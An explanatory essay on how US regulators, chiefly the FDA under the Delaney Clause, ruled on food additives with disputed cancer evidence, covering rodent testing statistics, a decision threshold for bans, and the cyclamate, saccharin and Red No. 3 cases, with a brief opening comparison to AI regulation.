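# How Regulators Act on Contested Evidence of Harm, from Food Additives to AI

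## How a disputed study becomes a legal decision

Food additives are substances that manufacturers add to food to preserve, sweeten, thicken or color it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve most of them before anyone may sell them, and a parallel law covers color additives. Since the 1950s, the FDA and its counterparts abroad have repeatedly had to rule on substances about which studies disagreed. One laboratory may find tumors in rats while another finds none, and surveys of people may not settle the question. The regulator must still decide whether to leave the additive on the market, where people will go on eating it, or remove it, and either decision may be a mistake. Lawmakers now face a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence, because studies conflict on how strongly chatbots persuade people and how emotionally dependent people become on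 them.

### How laboratories test an additive

Most disputes over cancer depend on one kind of experiment, the lifetime feeding study in rodents. *Redbook 2000* (2006), the FDA's guide for companies seeking approval, recommends testing two species, usually rats and mice, and starting with at least 50 animals of each sex in every group. One group eats ordinary feed. Three to five others eat feed containing the additive, each at a different dose, every day for 104 weeks, most of a rodent's life. Pathologists then dissect every animal and examine some forty tissues under the microscope. The top dose is the "maximum tolerated dose", the largest amount that does not shorten the animals' lives except by causing tumors. Companies estimate it beforehand in a shorter trial, perhaps three months long.

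Such doses are far above what people eat, and they draw ridicule whenever a ban makes the news. Researchers use them because harm at lower doses is hard to detect in a small group of rats. Suppose an additive gives tumors to a fraction p of rats. The chance that none of the 50 rats in a group develops one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 50 times. Setting that chance at 5%, the usual cut-off, gives a p of 5.8%. A shortcut called the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of animals, gives 6%. Finding no tumors in 50 rats is therefore compatible with an additive that causes them in about one rat in seventeen. Ruling out a risk of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 rats in a group.

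Comparison with untreated animals makes a small effect even harder to detect. If no control animal has a tumor, five of the 50 treated animals must develop one before the difference passes a standard one-sided test. *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, states that the design cannot detect a rise in tumors of 1% or less, even with hundreds of animals. Laboratories cannot afford enough rats to detect such small increases, so they raise the dose, assuming that a substance that harms a few people at ordinary doses will harm many rats at very high ones.

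Regulators also consider short-term tests for DNA damage, which take far less time than feeding studies. In the bacterial reverse mutation test, technicians expose bacteria to the substance and count the mutants. In the micronucleus test, they look for pieces of chromosome outside a cell's nucleus. Toxicologists call substances that directly damage DNA genotoxic. They are particularly suspicious of these substances because one damaged cell could, in principle, start a tumor, which makes a safe threshold hard to establish.

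Epidemiologists compare people who consume more of an additive with people who consume less. Unlike rat experiments, these studies cover humans at the doses they actually consume. But few people know how much of an additive they eat, cancers can take decades to appear, and heavy consumers of a product differ from light consumers in many other ways. The National Research Council's 1993 committee thought these weaknesses were the most likely reason scientists had identified so few human carcinogens.

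### Why the results conflict

The most familiar problem is dose. Large amounts of a chemical can overwhelm the enzymes that dispose of it. The 1993 committee gave the example of methylene chloride, a solvent. At high doses, mice process more of it through a pathway with reactive products, which may explain their liver tumors. If so, the test overestimates the danger at low doses. With vinyl chloride, the test underestimates the danger, because the enzyme pathway that makes the chemical carcinogenic has a small capacity and huge doses yield less of the harmful product than expected. Other chemicals cause thyroid tumors in rodents indirectly, by upsetting the animals' hormones.

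It is harder to say how often high doses give misleading results. The committee cited an analysis of 52 animal carcinogens that laboratories had tested at several doses. Thirty-four caused a statistically significant excess of tumors at a dose below the highest tested, and 15 of the other 18 caused an excess that was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that most positive results are artifacts of the top dose, although the lower doses were also high.

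Test results also vary by species and sex. *Inter-species comparisons of carcinogenicity* (Purchase, 1980) collected results for 250 chemicals and found that 43 gave different results in different species. A newer review, *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026), draws on two analyses of cancer tests. Results for males and females of the same species agreed in 65% of cases in one analysis and 86% in the other, while results for rats and mice agreed in 36% and 74%. The gap between 36% and 74% is so wide that differences in how analysts select studies and count agreement probably explain part of it. Results can differ even when the same test is repeated. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an article on uncertainty in toxicology, cites a comparison of 121 chemicals in which the rodent cancer test was 57% reproducible.

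The DNA tests are no more consistent. Karmaus and colleagues report that repeat tests gave the same result (positive, negative or ambiguous) between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the test. *Variability and uncertainty of data from genotoxicity test guidelines* (Raitano, Pronk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the official protocols have changed repeatedly and that databases mix old results with new, which may be one reason for the inconsistency.

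Studies sometimes conflict by chance. A pathologist who compares forty tissues in both sexes of two species makes many comparisons, and any of them could produce a false alarm. Twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, produce at least one 64% of the time. The figure for a feeding study is lower, because rare tumors seldom reach statistical significance by chance. Still, an excess of tumors in one organ, in one sex of one species, is a typical chance result, and a real but specific effect can look the same.

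Financial interests enter the process because the manufacturer pays for the tests and reports the results. In the *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, drug regulators judged 45 two-year rat studies of new medicines, calling 24 negative, 13 positive and 8 equivocal. The companies had reported seven of the eight equivocal studies as negative. Eight studies is a small sample, and they tested drugs, not additives. But companies and regulators interpreted the same studies differently where the data were open to interpretation.

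By the 1993 committee's count, all of the roughly 39 known human carcinogens that laboratories had adequately tested caused cancer in at least one animal species. The reverse inference, from cancer in animals to cancer in people, is much weaker. *Animal to human translation*, a review of how well animal tests predict human effects, describes 287 drugs that were tested for cancer in rodents. Of the 161 that tested positive, only 20% also showed carcinogenicity in humans, compared with 10% of those that tested negative. The rate for all the drugs was about 16%, so a positive rodent test raised the probability that a drug showed carcinogenicity in humans from 16% to 20%, and a negative one lowered it to 10%. That is a small shift for a two-year experiment, although human evidence is poor enough that some of the other 80% of positives may be undetected carcinogens.

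### Hazard, risk and the acceptable dose

Regulators distinguish hazard from risk, which news reports tend to merge. A hazard is the potential to cause harm. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) describes risk as "the likelihood that the harm will actually occur" under specific conditions, such as how much of the substance people consume. Rat studies at the maximum tolerated dose are mainly evidence of hazard. Estimating the risk to people also requires an estimate of the dose they receive.

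The method is standard for harms other than cancer. Toxicologists find the no observed adverse effect level, the highest tested dose that produced no observed harmful effect. Under its current regulations (*Food Additive Safety*, eCFR), the FDA then divides that dose by 100 unless evidence justifies another factor. By convention, the 100 combines a factor of ten for differences between animals and people with another ten for differences among people. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount judged safe to eat every day for life. The margin of exposure is the same no observed adverse effect level divided by the amount people actually consume.

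In a hypothetical example, rats that eat 50 milligrams of a sweetener per kilogram of body weight a day stay healthy, and rats at the next dose, 200 milligrams, suffer liver damage. The no observed adverse effect level is 50, so the acceptable daily intake, set 100 times lower, is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. If a can of soda contains 6 milligrams, an adult who drinks one a day takes in 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a margin of exposure of 500. A 20-kilogram child who drinks two cans takes in 0.6 milligrams per kilogram, which exceeds the acceptable daily intake and leaves a margin of 83. Exceeding the acceptable intake reduces the allowance for error, but it doesn't mean the child will fall ill, because the dose is still far below any that harmed the rats.

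### The 1958 law and the Delaney Clause

Until 1958, American law put the burden of proof on the government. In *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, the former FDA chief counsel Richard Merrill (1978) explains that the agency could not make manufacturers test their ingredients, so a manufacturer that ran no tests gave the government no test results to use. To act against a food, the agency had to ask the Justice Department to go to court, usually to seize the food, and to argue that an added poisonous substance might make it "injurious to health".

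The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 moved the burden of proof from the government to the manufacturer. A manufacturer must now petition the FDA with full reports of its safety studies, and the U.S. Code requires the agency to refuse if the data fail to establish that the proposed use will be safe. The working standard is a reasonable certainty of no harm. In judging safety, the FDA must consider likely consumption, the cumulative effect of related substances in the diet, and suitable safety factors. If two studies of equal quality contradict each other, the FDA must therefore refuse the additive, which would have stayed on sale under the old law. Congress exempted some ingredients, chiefly those that experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). A similar licensing scheme for color additives followed in 1960 without the GRAS exemption.

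Congress wrote one rigid exception, the Delaney Clause, into this general standard. It forbids the FDA to treat an additive as safe if studies show that it can "induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", or if other appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in humans or animals. Once the hazard is established, neither the dose nor the size of the risk matters.

The clause is named after James Delaney, a New York congressman who chaired hearings on chemicals in food from 1950 to 1952. Its supporters argued mainly that science could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen. The clause nearly failed, according to the legislative history in the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987). The FDA opposed it, arguing that the general safety standard already kept out carcinogens and that it made no sense to single out one disease. The House committee reported its bill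 on July 28, 1958 without the clause. Before the floor debate on August 13, Delaney persuaded the committee to add it. To "allay any lingering apprehension", the FDA's parent department withdrew its objection and suggested milder wording. Only one congressman openly opposed the change, predicting that the clause would be impossible to administer. Two years later Arthur Flemming, the secretary of that department, defended the same rule for color additives, telling Congress that nobody could say how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen.

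Flemming also insisted that the clause left scientists free to decide whether a substance had caused cancer, and in practice that freedom was considerable. The clause does not specify whether benign tumors count, or whether an additive "induces" a cancer that it merely hastens. Merrill describes how the FDA allowed selenium, a nutrient, in animal feed despite some evidence that it caused tumors, reasoning that the tumors followed liver damage, which low doses did not cause. Between the early 1950s and 1977, the agency banned 14 food constituents because they caused cancer in laboratory animals, but it expressly relied on the Delaney Clause for only three. Scientific judgment could settle whether the clause applied, but once it did, the FDA had no discretion to allow the additive, however useful it was.

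### Two errors and a threshold

A regulator can err by banning a harmless additive or by permitting a harmful one. Unless better evidence arrives, a stricter rule makes the second error less likely but the first more likely. The Delaney Clause can require the FDA to ban an additive it considers harmless. According to *Food Additive Reform*, an article from the Food and Drug Law Institute, the agency concluded that certain synthetic flavorings were safe for people but could not legally treat them as safe.

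Decision theory gives a simple way to trade the errors off. Let p be the probability that the additive is harmful, B the benefit lost by a wrong ban, and H the harm done by a wrong permission, after subtracting whatever good the additive does meanwhile. Permitting carries an expected loss of p × H. Banning carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. A ban is the better choice when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × B, and rearranging gives

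p > B / (B + H).

Suppose a dye only brightens candy, and wrongly banning it would cost $10 million a year while wrongly permitting it would cost $190 million. A ban has the lower expected cost if the probability of harm is above 10/200, or 5%. At a 20% probability, permission has an expected cost of $38 million a year and a ban $8 million, so the regulator should ban the dye. Now suppose a preservative prevents food poisoning, so that wrongly banning it would cost $400 million and wrongly permitting it $100 million. The threshold is then 80%. At the same 20% probability, permission has an expected cost of $20 million and a ban $320 million, so the same evidence supports permitting the preservative.

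The formula shows what legal standards assume. A rule that lets government act only when harm is more likely than not treats the two errors as equally bad, because B = H gives a threshold of one half. Someone who reads "reasonable certainty" as 95% (the law gives no number) is treating a wrong permission as 19 times as bad as a wrong ban. Congress seems to have reasoned roughly this way about pesticides and additives. Its 1954 law on pesticide residues required the FDA to weigh the need for an adequate food supply, and one congressman argued that farmers used pesticides "from necessity and not by choice". Many legislators and witnesses thought additives were optional and served only looks or marketing. If B is close to zero, so is the threshold, and a flat ban on suspected carcinogens sacrifices almost nothing. This argument fails for any additive that people would seriously miss.

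A new study therefore matters only if it can move p across the threshold. In the drug data, a rodent test moved the probability of human cancer from 16% to either 20% or 10%. Neither result would change the decision on the dye, where the threshold is 5%, or on the preservative, where it is 80%. The test could change a decision only if the threshold were between 10% and 20%.

The formula leaves out at least three things, the first of which is whether anyone can undo a loss. The FDA can readmit an additive after a wrong ban, but nobody can undo cancers that began years earlier, which is a reason to act at a lower probability of harm than the formula suggests.

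It also treats the choice as final, though a regulator can often wait for evidence. Suppose B is $30 million a year and H is $100 million a year, with p again at 20%. The threshold is 23%, so permitting the additive is narrowly better, with an expected loss of $20 million a year, or $200 million over ten years. If a two-year study could settle the question for certain, the regulator could permit the additive in the meantime and then act on the result. The expected loss would fall to $40 million, so the study would be worth up to $160 million. Real studies are much less conclusive, and the calculation holds only if the regulator does act on the result.

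Finally, the formula adds up losses that fall on different people. When a regulator wrongly bans an additive, the manufacturer knows exactly what it has lost and can hire lawyers, while consumers lose a little each. People made ill by an additive that should have been banned can almost never trace the illness to it. Complaints to the regulator are therefore a poor guide to which error is larger.

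People who think that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning gives too little protection often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states the weak form. Where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it is consistent with the threshold formula, since a large H justifies action at a low p. The strong form holds that an activity that might cause harm should not go ahead until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The usual objection is that bans can cause harm too. Sodium nitrite in cured meat was suspected of causing cancer in the 1970s, but it also prevents botulism, so a principle that forbids every possible harm would forbid both keeping it and removing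 it. Defenders can reply that the strong form suits new and dispensable products, where the effects of doing without are known. The 1958 Amendment comes close to the strong form but requires only reasonable certainty of safety. The Delaney Clause is stricter because it bars any additive that has caused cancer in animals, even if the risk to people is proven to be tiny.

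## Cyclamate and saccharin: two sweeteners, one law, opposite outcomes

Cyclamate and saccharin are calorie-free artificial sweeteners. In the 1950s and 1960s, Americans usually consumed them together, in a blend of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin. Cyclamate is about 30 times as sweet as sugar and saccharin about 300 times, so each supplied roughly half the sweetness. Rats that ate very large amounts of the sweeteners developed bladder tumors, and the FDA acted against both under the same statute. It banned cyclamate in 1969 and has never readmitted it. In 1977 it proposed to ban saccharin, but Congress intervened, and saccharin is still on sale.

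### The 1969 rat study

Abbott Laboratories, an American drug company, made cyclamate. In the 1950s the FDA treated the sweetener as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), so Abbott did not have to petition for approval. Diet soda then became popular. *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings, 1984), a doctoral thesis on the politics of sweeteners, reports that cyclamate replaced 0.3 pounds of sugar per American in 1960 and 2.2 pounds in 1968. By 1968, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, an FDA advisory panel estimated that three-quarters of the population consumed artificial sweeteners.

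Scientists' doubts about cyclamate grew as sales rose. In 1962 the National Academy of Sciences questioned whether enough was known about it to justify such wide use. In 1966 two Japanese scientists found that some people's bodies convert part of it into cyclohexylamine, a toxic chemical, which contradicted Abbott's assurances. At the FDA, one researcher found that cyclohexylamine broke chromosomes in test animals, and another saw deformities in chicken embryos injected with cyclamate.

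Abbott had sponsored the study that ended sales. Bernard Oser divided 320 rats into four groups of 80. One ate ordinary feed, and the others ate a low, medium or high dose of the ten-to-one mixture. The high dose corresponded to 3,000 tablets a day of Sucaryl, Abbott's tabletop sweetener. Oser found 12 bladder tumors in the high-dose group and none in the other groups. Pathologists classed between four and eight of the tumors as cancers. Oser also recorded 15 cases of shrunken testicles.

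That pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the mixture had no effect, the probability that all 12 tumors would fall in the high-dose group rather than the control group is about one in 6,400. Abbott argued that cyclamate, saccharin or cyclohexylamine could each have caused the tumors. The experiment was a reasonable test of the product people were buying, but it could not show which substance was responsible. Cummings explains that officials blamed cyclamate partly because the mixture contained much more of it and partly because the Academy had been warning about it for years.

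Abbott reported the results to the government on October 13, 1969. Academy scientists recommended taking cyclamate off the list of safe ingredients, and on October 18 the secretary of the FDA's parent department did so. The agency at first planned to let people with diabetes, high blood pressure or obesity have limited amounts, and its medical advisers set a maximum of 168 milligrams a day. As Time reported in 1970, the FDA then dropped that exception and banned cyclamate even in prescription drugs.

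### Abbott tries to return

Once cyclamate lost its GRAS status, the burden of proof fell on Abbott. The FDA didn't need to defend Oser's study, and unresolved doubts counted against the company.

Abbott petitioned in 1973 with new studies. Oser expressed doubts about using the original experiment as the basis for a ban, and about five years after the ban the president of the National Academy of Sciences said that in his personal view the experiments were badly designed and "did not warrant any action at the time". The FDA asked the National Cancer Institute to convene a committee, which concluded in 1976 that the evidence "did not establish the carcinogenicity of cyclamate" in animals. The committee drew no conclusion about people and recommended further research.

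Both sides thought the report supported them. The FDA stressed that the committee had not declared cyclamate safe, and Abbott answered that no committee could have gone further. Abbott had a point, since no number of rat studies that find no harm can exclude a very small risk. But the FDA thought the data did not establish even a reasonable certainty of no harm, and it denied the petition in 1976.

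Abbott then spent three years before an administrative law judge, who ruled against it. In 1980 the FDA commissioner issued the final refusal, holding that cyclamate "had not been shown not to cause cancer or heritable genetic damage". The agency added that some people would use far too much cyclamate once it was freely available, and that nobody could control this.

Heritable genetic damage had not been the reason for the 1969 ban. Cummings observes that the FDA defended its old decision with newer concerns, and to Abbott it must have seemed that the agency was changing its requirements. The FDA's position was still legally sound, because a petition raises the whole question of whether an additive is safe, and answering the original accusation settles only part of it. Disproving the cancer finding therefore could not by itself bring cyclamate back.

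The case that cyclamate causes cancer weakened further in the 1980s. In 1985 the FDA's own Cancer Assessment Committee concluded that cyclamate itself is not a carcinogen, according to *Let Them Eat Cake* (1997), a Harvard student paper on the history of sweeteners. The National Academy of Sciences did not find it to be a carcinogen either, but thought it might contribute to tumors, presumably by strengthening the effect of something else. *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners*, a newer review by Marchitti, Boon and colleagues (2025), reports that official evaluations have consistently cleared cyclamate in every species tested. One of its four authors works for the American Beverage Association, a trade group for drink makers, so the Academy's reservation is worth keeping in mind.

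Marchitti and colleagues also give a reason to distrust Oser's result. The rats with tumors had bladder parasites and calcium deposits in the urinary tract, both known to contribute to bladder tumors in rats. Other laboratories later ran well-controlled studies of the same mixture and could not reproduce the tumors.

### Cyclamate today

The US ban on cyclamate is still in force. Under *Cyclamate and its derivatives*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, food with any detectable amount of cyclamate is adulterated and therefore illegal to sell. The European Union, the United Kingdom and more than 100 other countries allow cyclamate. The EU's scientific committee set an acceptable daily intake of 7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 420 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. That is two and a half times the limit the FDA's advisers proposed for diabetics in 1970.

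European regulators have worried more about fertility than cancer, because cyclohexylamine damages the testicles of rats. When the EU committee reviewed cyclamate in 2000, new studies of people showed no sign of harm to reproduction, according to *SCF Opinion on Food Additive E952*, a summary on proe.info. The committee thought one of these studies, of workers exposed to cyclohexylamine, was hard to interpret. EFSA is now reviewing the sweetener again. *Update on the Re-evaluation of Sweeteners* (Lodi, 2026) reports that the work began early this year, covers DNA damage and the animal and human evidence, and should finish by June 2027.

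The American ban on cyclamate has outlasted the evidence for it mainly because nothing in the law makes it lapse. The FDA has no duty to reopen the question when a study loses credibility. To get the ban lifted, someone has to file a petition, pay for studies that meet current standards, and answer every open question about cancer, fertility and genetic effects. The reward is probably small, because cyclamate is an old chemical that competitors could also sell once the FDA approved it, and food companies now have several other sweeteners.

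### Saccharin and the Canadian study

A chemist discovered saccharin in 1879, long before cyclamate, and by the 1970s it was the only artificial sweetener that Americans could buy. Its troubles began in 1972, when a two-generation rat study, partly funded by the sugar industry, found bladder tumors in males. In such a study, researchers feed the substance to the parents and then to their offspring for life, so the offspring are also exposed in the womb and through their mothers' milk. Most of the tumors occurred in the second generation.

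The FDA took saccharin off its safe list too, but it did not ban it. It issued an interim food additive regulation, which kept saccharin on sale while research continued. An impurity in commercial saccharin, orthotoluenesulfonamide (OTS), might plausibly have caused the tumors, so Canada's health ministry ran its own two-generation study to find out. In 1977 it reported bladder tumors in both generations and attributed them to saccharin, not the impurity. *Ortho-toluene sulphonamide and saccharin in the promotion of bladder cancer* (1980), a British study, later found no evidence that OTS played a causal role.

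In the studies that implicated saccharin, rats ate very large doses, equal to 5% or 7.5% of their feed. An adult rat eats roughly a twentieth of its weight each day, so a 5% diet supplies about 2.5 grams of saccharin per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram person, that would be 150 grams a day, or 150 times the one gram that the National Academy of Sciences had considered acceptable.

In April 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin from food, drinks, cosmetics and most drugs. It announced that the Canadian study showed "unequivocally that saccharin causes bladder tumors in the test animals", and under the Delaney Clause that finding was enough. The agency also calculated that if every American drank one saccharin-sweetened beverage a day for life, there would be between zero and 1,200 extra cases of bladder cancer a year, but this estimate had no bearing on whether the clause applied.

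The upper figure follows from an individual lifetime risk of four in 10,000. Among the roughly 220 million people in the United States, that would be 88,000 cases over a 70-year lifetime, or about 1,250 a year, close to the FDA's number. Americans were then developing about 30,000 bladder cancers a year, so even the worst case would have raised the total by around 4%.

### What studies of people could detect

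Opponents of the ban pointed out that millions of people had eaten saccharin for decades without any visible epidemic. Some evidence supported them. British researchers compared saccharin use with bladder cancer deaths between 1911 and 1970 and did not find the rise that heavy wartime consumption should have caused if saccharin were carcinogenic. Two studies of diabetics, who use more sweetener than most people, also found no link.

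By contrast, a Canadian study published in 1977 found a higher risk of bladder cancer among men who used artificial sweeteners, but not among women who did. It compared 632 bladder cancer patients with similar people who did not have the disease. The result for men was statistically significant only for sweeteners they added at the table, not for drinks and foods that contained them.

The National Cancer Institute began a much larger study in 1978, at the request of Congress. It covered about 9,000 people, of whom 3,010 had bladder cancer, and found no overall association between the disease and past sweetener use. Risk rose slightly with consumption in two subgroups, white women who did not smoke and white men who smoked heavily. Critics attributed these results to chance. That is plausible when a study compares many subgroups, and nobody has offered an obvious reason why these two would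 be more vulnerable.

Although the study was the largest of its kind, it was also too small to distinguish the FDA's worst-case estimate, a rise in risk of about 4%, from no effect. Even if half of the patients and half of the healthy participants had used sweeteners, which is about the best case for detecting a difference, random variation could still have shifted the estimated risk by around 9% in either direction. The study could make a big effect very unlikely, but it could not rule out one as small as the FDA's estimate.

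### The argument over the ban

The 1977 dispute over saccharin was largely about whether tumors in rats were good evidence of a risk to people. Critics argued that a person would have to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match the test doses, and that the tumors might occur only at such high doses. They also doubted that rodents were a good model for people. One industry scientist claimed that humans repair their DNA better than any other animal.

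Defenders of the tests made the usual argument that high doses compensate for the small number of animals, and added that rats live short lives and excrete chemicals quickly. They could also point out that nearly all known human carcinogens caused cancer in rats or mice too. The absence of human cancers proved little, because bladder cancer can take 10 to 40 years to appear and diet soda had been popular for less than two decades. Children were the particular worry, because they were drinking large quantities of diet soda and the two-generation studies suggested that early exposure was the most dangerous.

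Supporters of saccharin mostly cited its benefits, saying that it let diabetics eat sweet things, helped people watch their weight, spared their teeth and made some medicines easier to swallow. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress, examined these claims in an October 1977 report and found that nobody had tested whether using such sweeteners measurably improved health. Sweeteners might even keep up a taste for sugar. The office accepted that many people valued having a sweetener available, which it called a psychological benefit.

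On the risk, the same report supported the FDA's reading of the animal evidence but not its estimate of human cases. The office concluded that animal tests can reliably predict that a substance will cause cancer in humans, and that saccharin was therefore a potential human carcinogen. But it found no reliable way to calculate the number of human cases from tumors in rats. It also commissioned 12 quick laboratory tests for genetic damage, to show Congress how useful such tests could be. Of the ten completed by the time of the report, three were positive and seven negative, which was little help in reaching a decision.

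### What Congress did

Many consumers were angry that they might lose the last artificial sweetener on the market, and the diet food industry campaigned against the proposed ban. Congress responded with the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*, which became law on November 23, 1977. It barred the government for 18 months from restricting saccharin based on studies already available. The government could still act on new evidence of harm, so Congress had suspended the Delaney Clause only for the existing rat studies.

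The Act also required the FDA's parent department to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study saccharin's impurities, the health benefits of sweeteners, how well animal tests predict human cancer, and whether food law should weigh risks against benefits. The department had to report the results to Congress within 15 months.

Meanwhile, every package had to warn that "use of this product may be hazardous to your health" and that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Stores had to display a similar notice near the products. Cummings doubts that advice to moderate consumption could protect the people most at risk. Children could still buy as much diet soda as they liked, and few consumers knew that their toothpaste and mouthwash contained saccharin.

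The moratorium expired in May 1979. Congress did not renew it until June 1980, when *Public Law 96-273* (1980) extended it to the middle of 1981. For about a year, the FDA was free to ban saccharin but chose not to. Congress kept renewing the moratorium into the 1990s, and the FDA formally withdrew its proposal in 1991.

Later research did not clear saccharin at first. The Academy reported that it was a weak carcinogen in animals and could strengthen the effect of other carcinogens, while the human evidence neither proved nor disproved a link. Then the diet industry's trade association, the Calorie Control Council, paid for the largest animal study of the question, with more than 2,000 rats and doses from 1% to 7.5% of the diet. The council expected to show that extreme doses had caused the tumors in the Canadian study. The rats again developed bladder tumors, although the number fell steeply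 as the dose decreased. This is unusually persuasive evidence that the effect was real, because the sponsor had hoped for the opposite.

### Why rats were a poor guide

The explanation came from research on how the tumors form. In the proposed sequence, described by Marchitti and colleagues, sodium saccharin binds to proteins in the rat's urine, and a deposit containing calcium phosphate forms, along with crystals. These scrape the bladder lining and kill some of its cells. The lining's cells then divide faster than usual to replace them, and in a small percentage of rats this constant regrowth leads to tumors. The process does not require saccharin to damage DNA.

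The process requires rat urine that is highly concentrated, rich in protein and calcium phosphate, and at a pH of 6.5 or above. Human urine differs enough that scientists do not expect the crystals to form in people. Sodium saccharin causes the tumors, but calcium saccharin and the plain acid do not, which suggests that the saccharin molecule itself is not the carcinogen.

The mechanism explains much of the earlier evidence. Tumors appear only when saccharin makes up at least 1% to 3% of the diet, which fits the steep fall in the industry's study. They also require exposure during the first 30 days of life, which fits the concentration of tumors in the second generation. If the crystals do not form in people, that would also explain why the National Cancer Institute found no general increase.

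It also casts doubt on a popular account of the cyclamate study. Cummings, writing in 1984, thought saccharin had probably caused Oser's tumors. But saccharin was one-eleventh of the mixture, so the mixture would have had to make up at least 11% of the rats' feed for saccharin to reach 1%. Parasites and calcium deposits seem a more likely explanation than either sweetener.

Official bodies gradually accepted the new evidence. In 1999 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer moved saccharin from "possibly carcinogenic to humans" to a category for substances it cannot classify. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of substances "reasonably anticipated" to be human carcinogens. The European Food Safety Authority's 2024 *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)* describes scientific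 agreement that the rat tumors are not relevant to humans. The agency raised the acceptable daily intake from 5 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight because the old limit was based on those tumors.

### When the warning label ended

Some accounts date the end of the warning label to 1996, almost certainly because they confuse it with the notice required in stores. Paragraph (o) of the food statute required the warning on packages, and paragraph (p) required the store notice. The only operative sentence of *Public Law 104-124* (1996) strikes paragraph (p). *Let Them Eat Cake*, written the following year, still treats the package warning as current and criticizes its tiny print.

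Congress repealed paragraph (o) in a large spending bill that President Clinton signed on December 21, 2000, according to *Congress clears saccharin* (2003) in the trade magazine Food Engineering. By then, the warning had been on packages for almost 23 years. *Saccharin warning labels removed*, in Packaging World, notes that the spending process allowed no hearings on the change. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that some studies still linked saccharin to cancer, and it advised people to avoid the sweetener.

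### Why the outcomes differed

The strength of the evidence does not explain why cyclamate was banned and saccharin stayed legal. At the time of each decision, the evidence against saccharin was stronger, because several laboratories had produced tumors with it, whereas the cyclamate ban rested chiefly on a single study of a mixture. In 1984 Cummings wrote that research had virtually exonerated cyclamate and corroborated the evidence against saccharin.

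The availability of a substitute made a large difference. Dieters who lost cyclamate in 1969 could switch to saccharin, and few protested, but those facing a saccharin ban in 1977 had no alternative. Under the threshold formula, banning saccharin required a higher probability of harm because the loss from a wrong ban was larger, at least as consumers saw it. The FDA could not consider this for either sweetener, since the law did not let it weigh an additive's benefits. Congress could, and effectively did for saccharin, although it acted before anyone had studied whether those benefits existed.

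Cyclamate never attracted that kind of political support, so its fate depended on the burden of proof, which fell on Abbott. The company could not resolve every remaining doubt to the FDA's satisfaction. Saccharin had also lost its GRAS status, and on a strict reading of the law its makers were in a worse position than Abbott. The discovery about rat urine might not have saved saccharin, because the Delaney Clause covers additives that cause cancer in "man or animal", and sodium saccharin does cause cancer in rats.

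The legislators who voted for the saccharin moratorium in 1977 had no better evidence than the FDA, so the outcome doesn't show that Congress judged the sweetener better. Nobody knew at the time why the rats were getting tumors. If saccharin had caused cancer in people, many of the cases would have appeared only after Congress had removed the warning label, because of the delay between exposure and disease.

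## Red No. 3: a ban the regulator said safety did not require

Red No. 3, also called erythrosine, is a synthetic dye best known for coloring maraschino cherries. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval for food and swallowed medicines because it causes thyroid tumors in male rats. In the same order, *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), the agency concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm. The Delaney Clause, however, bars additives found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress had stopped the FDA from banning saccharin under the clause in 1977, but it made no such exception for Red No. 3.

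### Banned in lipstick, legal in candy

Federal officials first listed Red No. 3 as a permitted food color in 1907. When Congress created the licensing scheme for colors in 1960, dyes already in use went onto a provisional list while their makers tested them. In 1969 the FDA gave the dye a permanent listing for food and swallowed drugs, but its listing for cosmetics and drugs applied to the skin stayed provisional.

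In February 1990 the FDA, citing the rat tumors, declined to extend the provisional listing. That ended the dye's use in lipstick but not in candy, although people swallow far more of it from candy than from lipstick. Candy was unaffected because the dye's use in food had a permanent listing. A provisional listing expired unless the FDA renewed it, whereas a permanent listing lasts until the agency repeals it by formal order, and no deadline forced the FDA to issue such an order.

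According to FDLI, the FDA avoided applying the Delaney Clause whenever it could. By 2019, when the FDA's Cancer Assessment Committee reviewed Red No. 3, the agency's scientists thought the dye was unlikely to cause tumors in people at the amounts they ate.

In 2008, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, filed a broad petition about food dyes, and the FDA counted its 2025 order as a partial reply. In October 2022, CSPI, twenty other organizations, and three individual scientists and health experts petitioned specifically against Red No. 3, as Shaheen recounts in a law review note. This petition relied on the Delaney Clause, so the FDA could not answer it by showing that the risk was small.

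Food makers have until January 15, 2027 to stop using the dye, two weeks after a California ban on it takes effect, and drug makers have until January 18, 2028. Food made with the dye before the 2027 deadline will remain legal to sell.

### What the rats showed

The evidence of cancer came from two lifetime feeding studies in rats, which Borzelleca and colleagues published together in 1987. At the highest dose, the dye made up 4% of the feed. That is roughly 2 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, or 8,000 times the FDA's highest estimate of what people consume. Male rats developed thyroid tumors, but female rats did not, nor did mice, gerbils or dogs of either sex.

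Chance is an unlikely explanation for these tumors, although a result confined to one organ, in one sex of one species, can easily be due to chance. The FDA judged both studies positive. Three other bodies had also concluded that the dye caused cancer in male rats: a subcommittee of the US National Toxicology Program, the European Commission's food committee, and JECFA, an expert committee on food additives run by two United Nations agencies.

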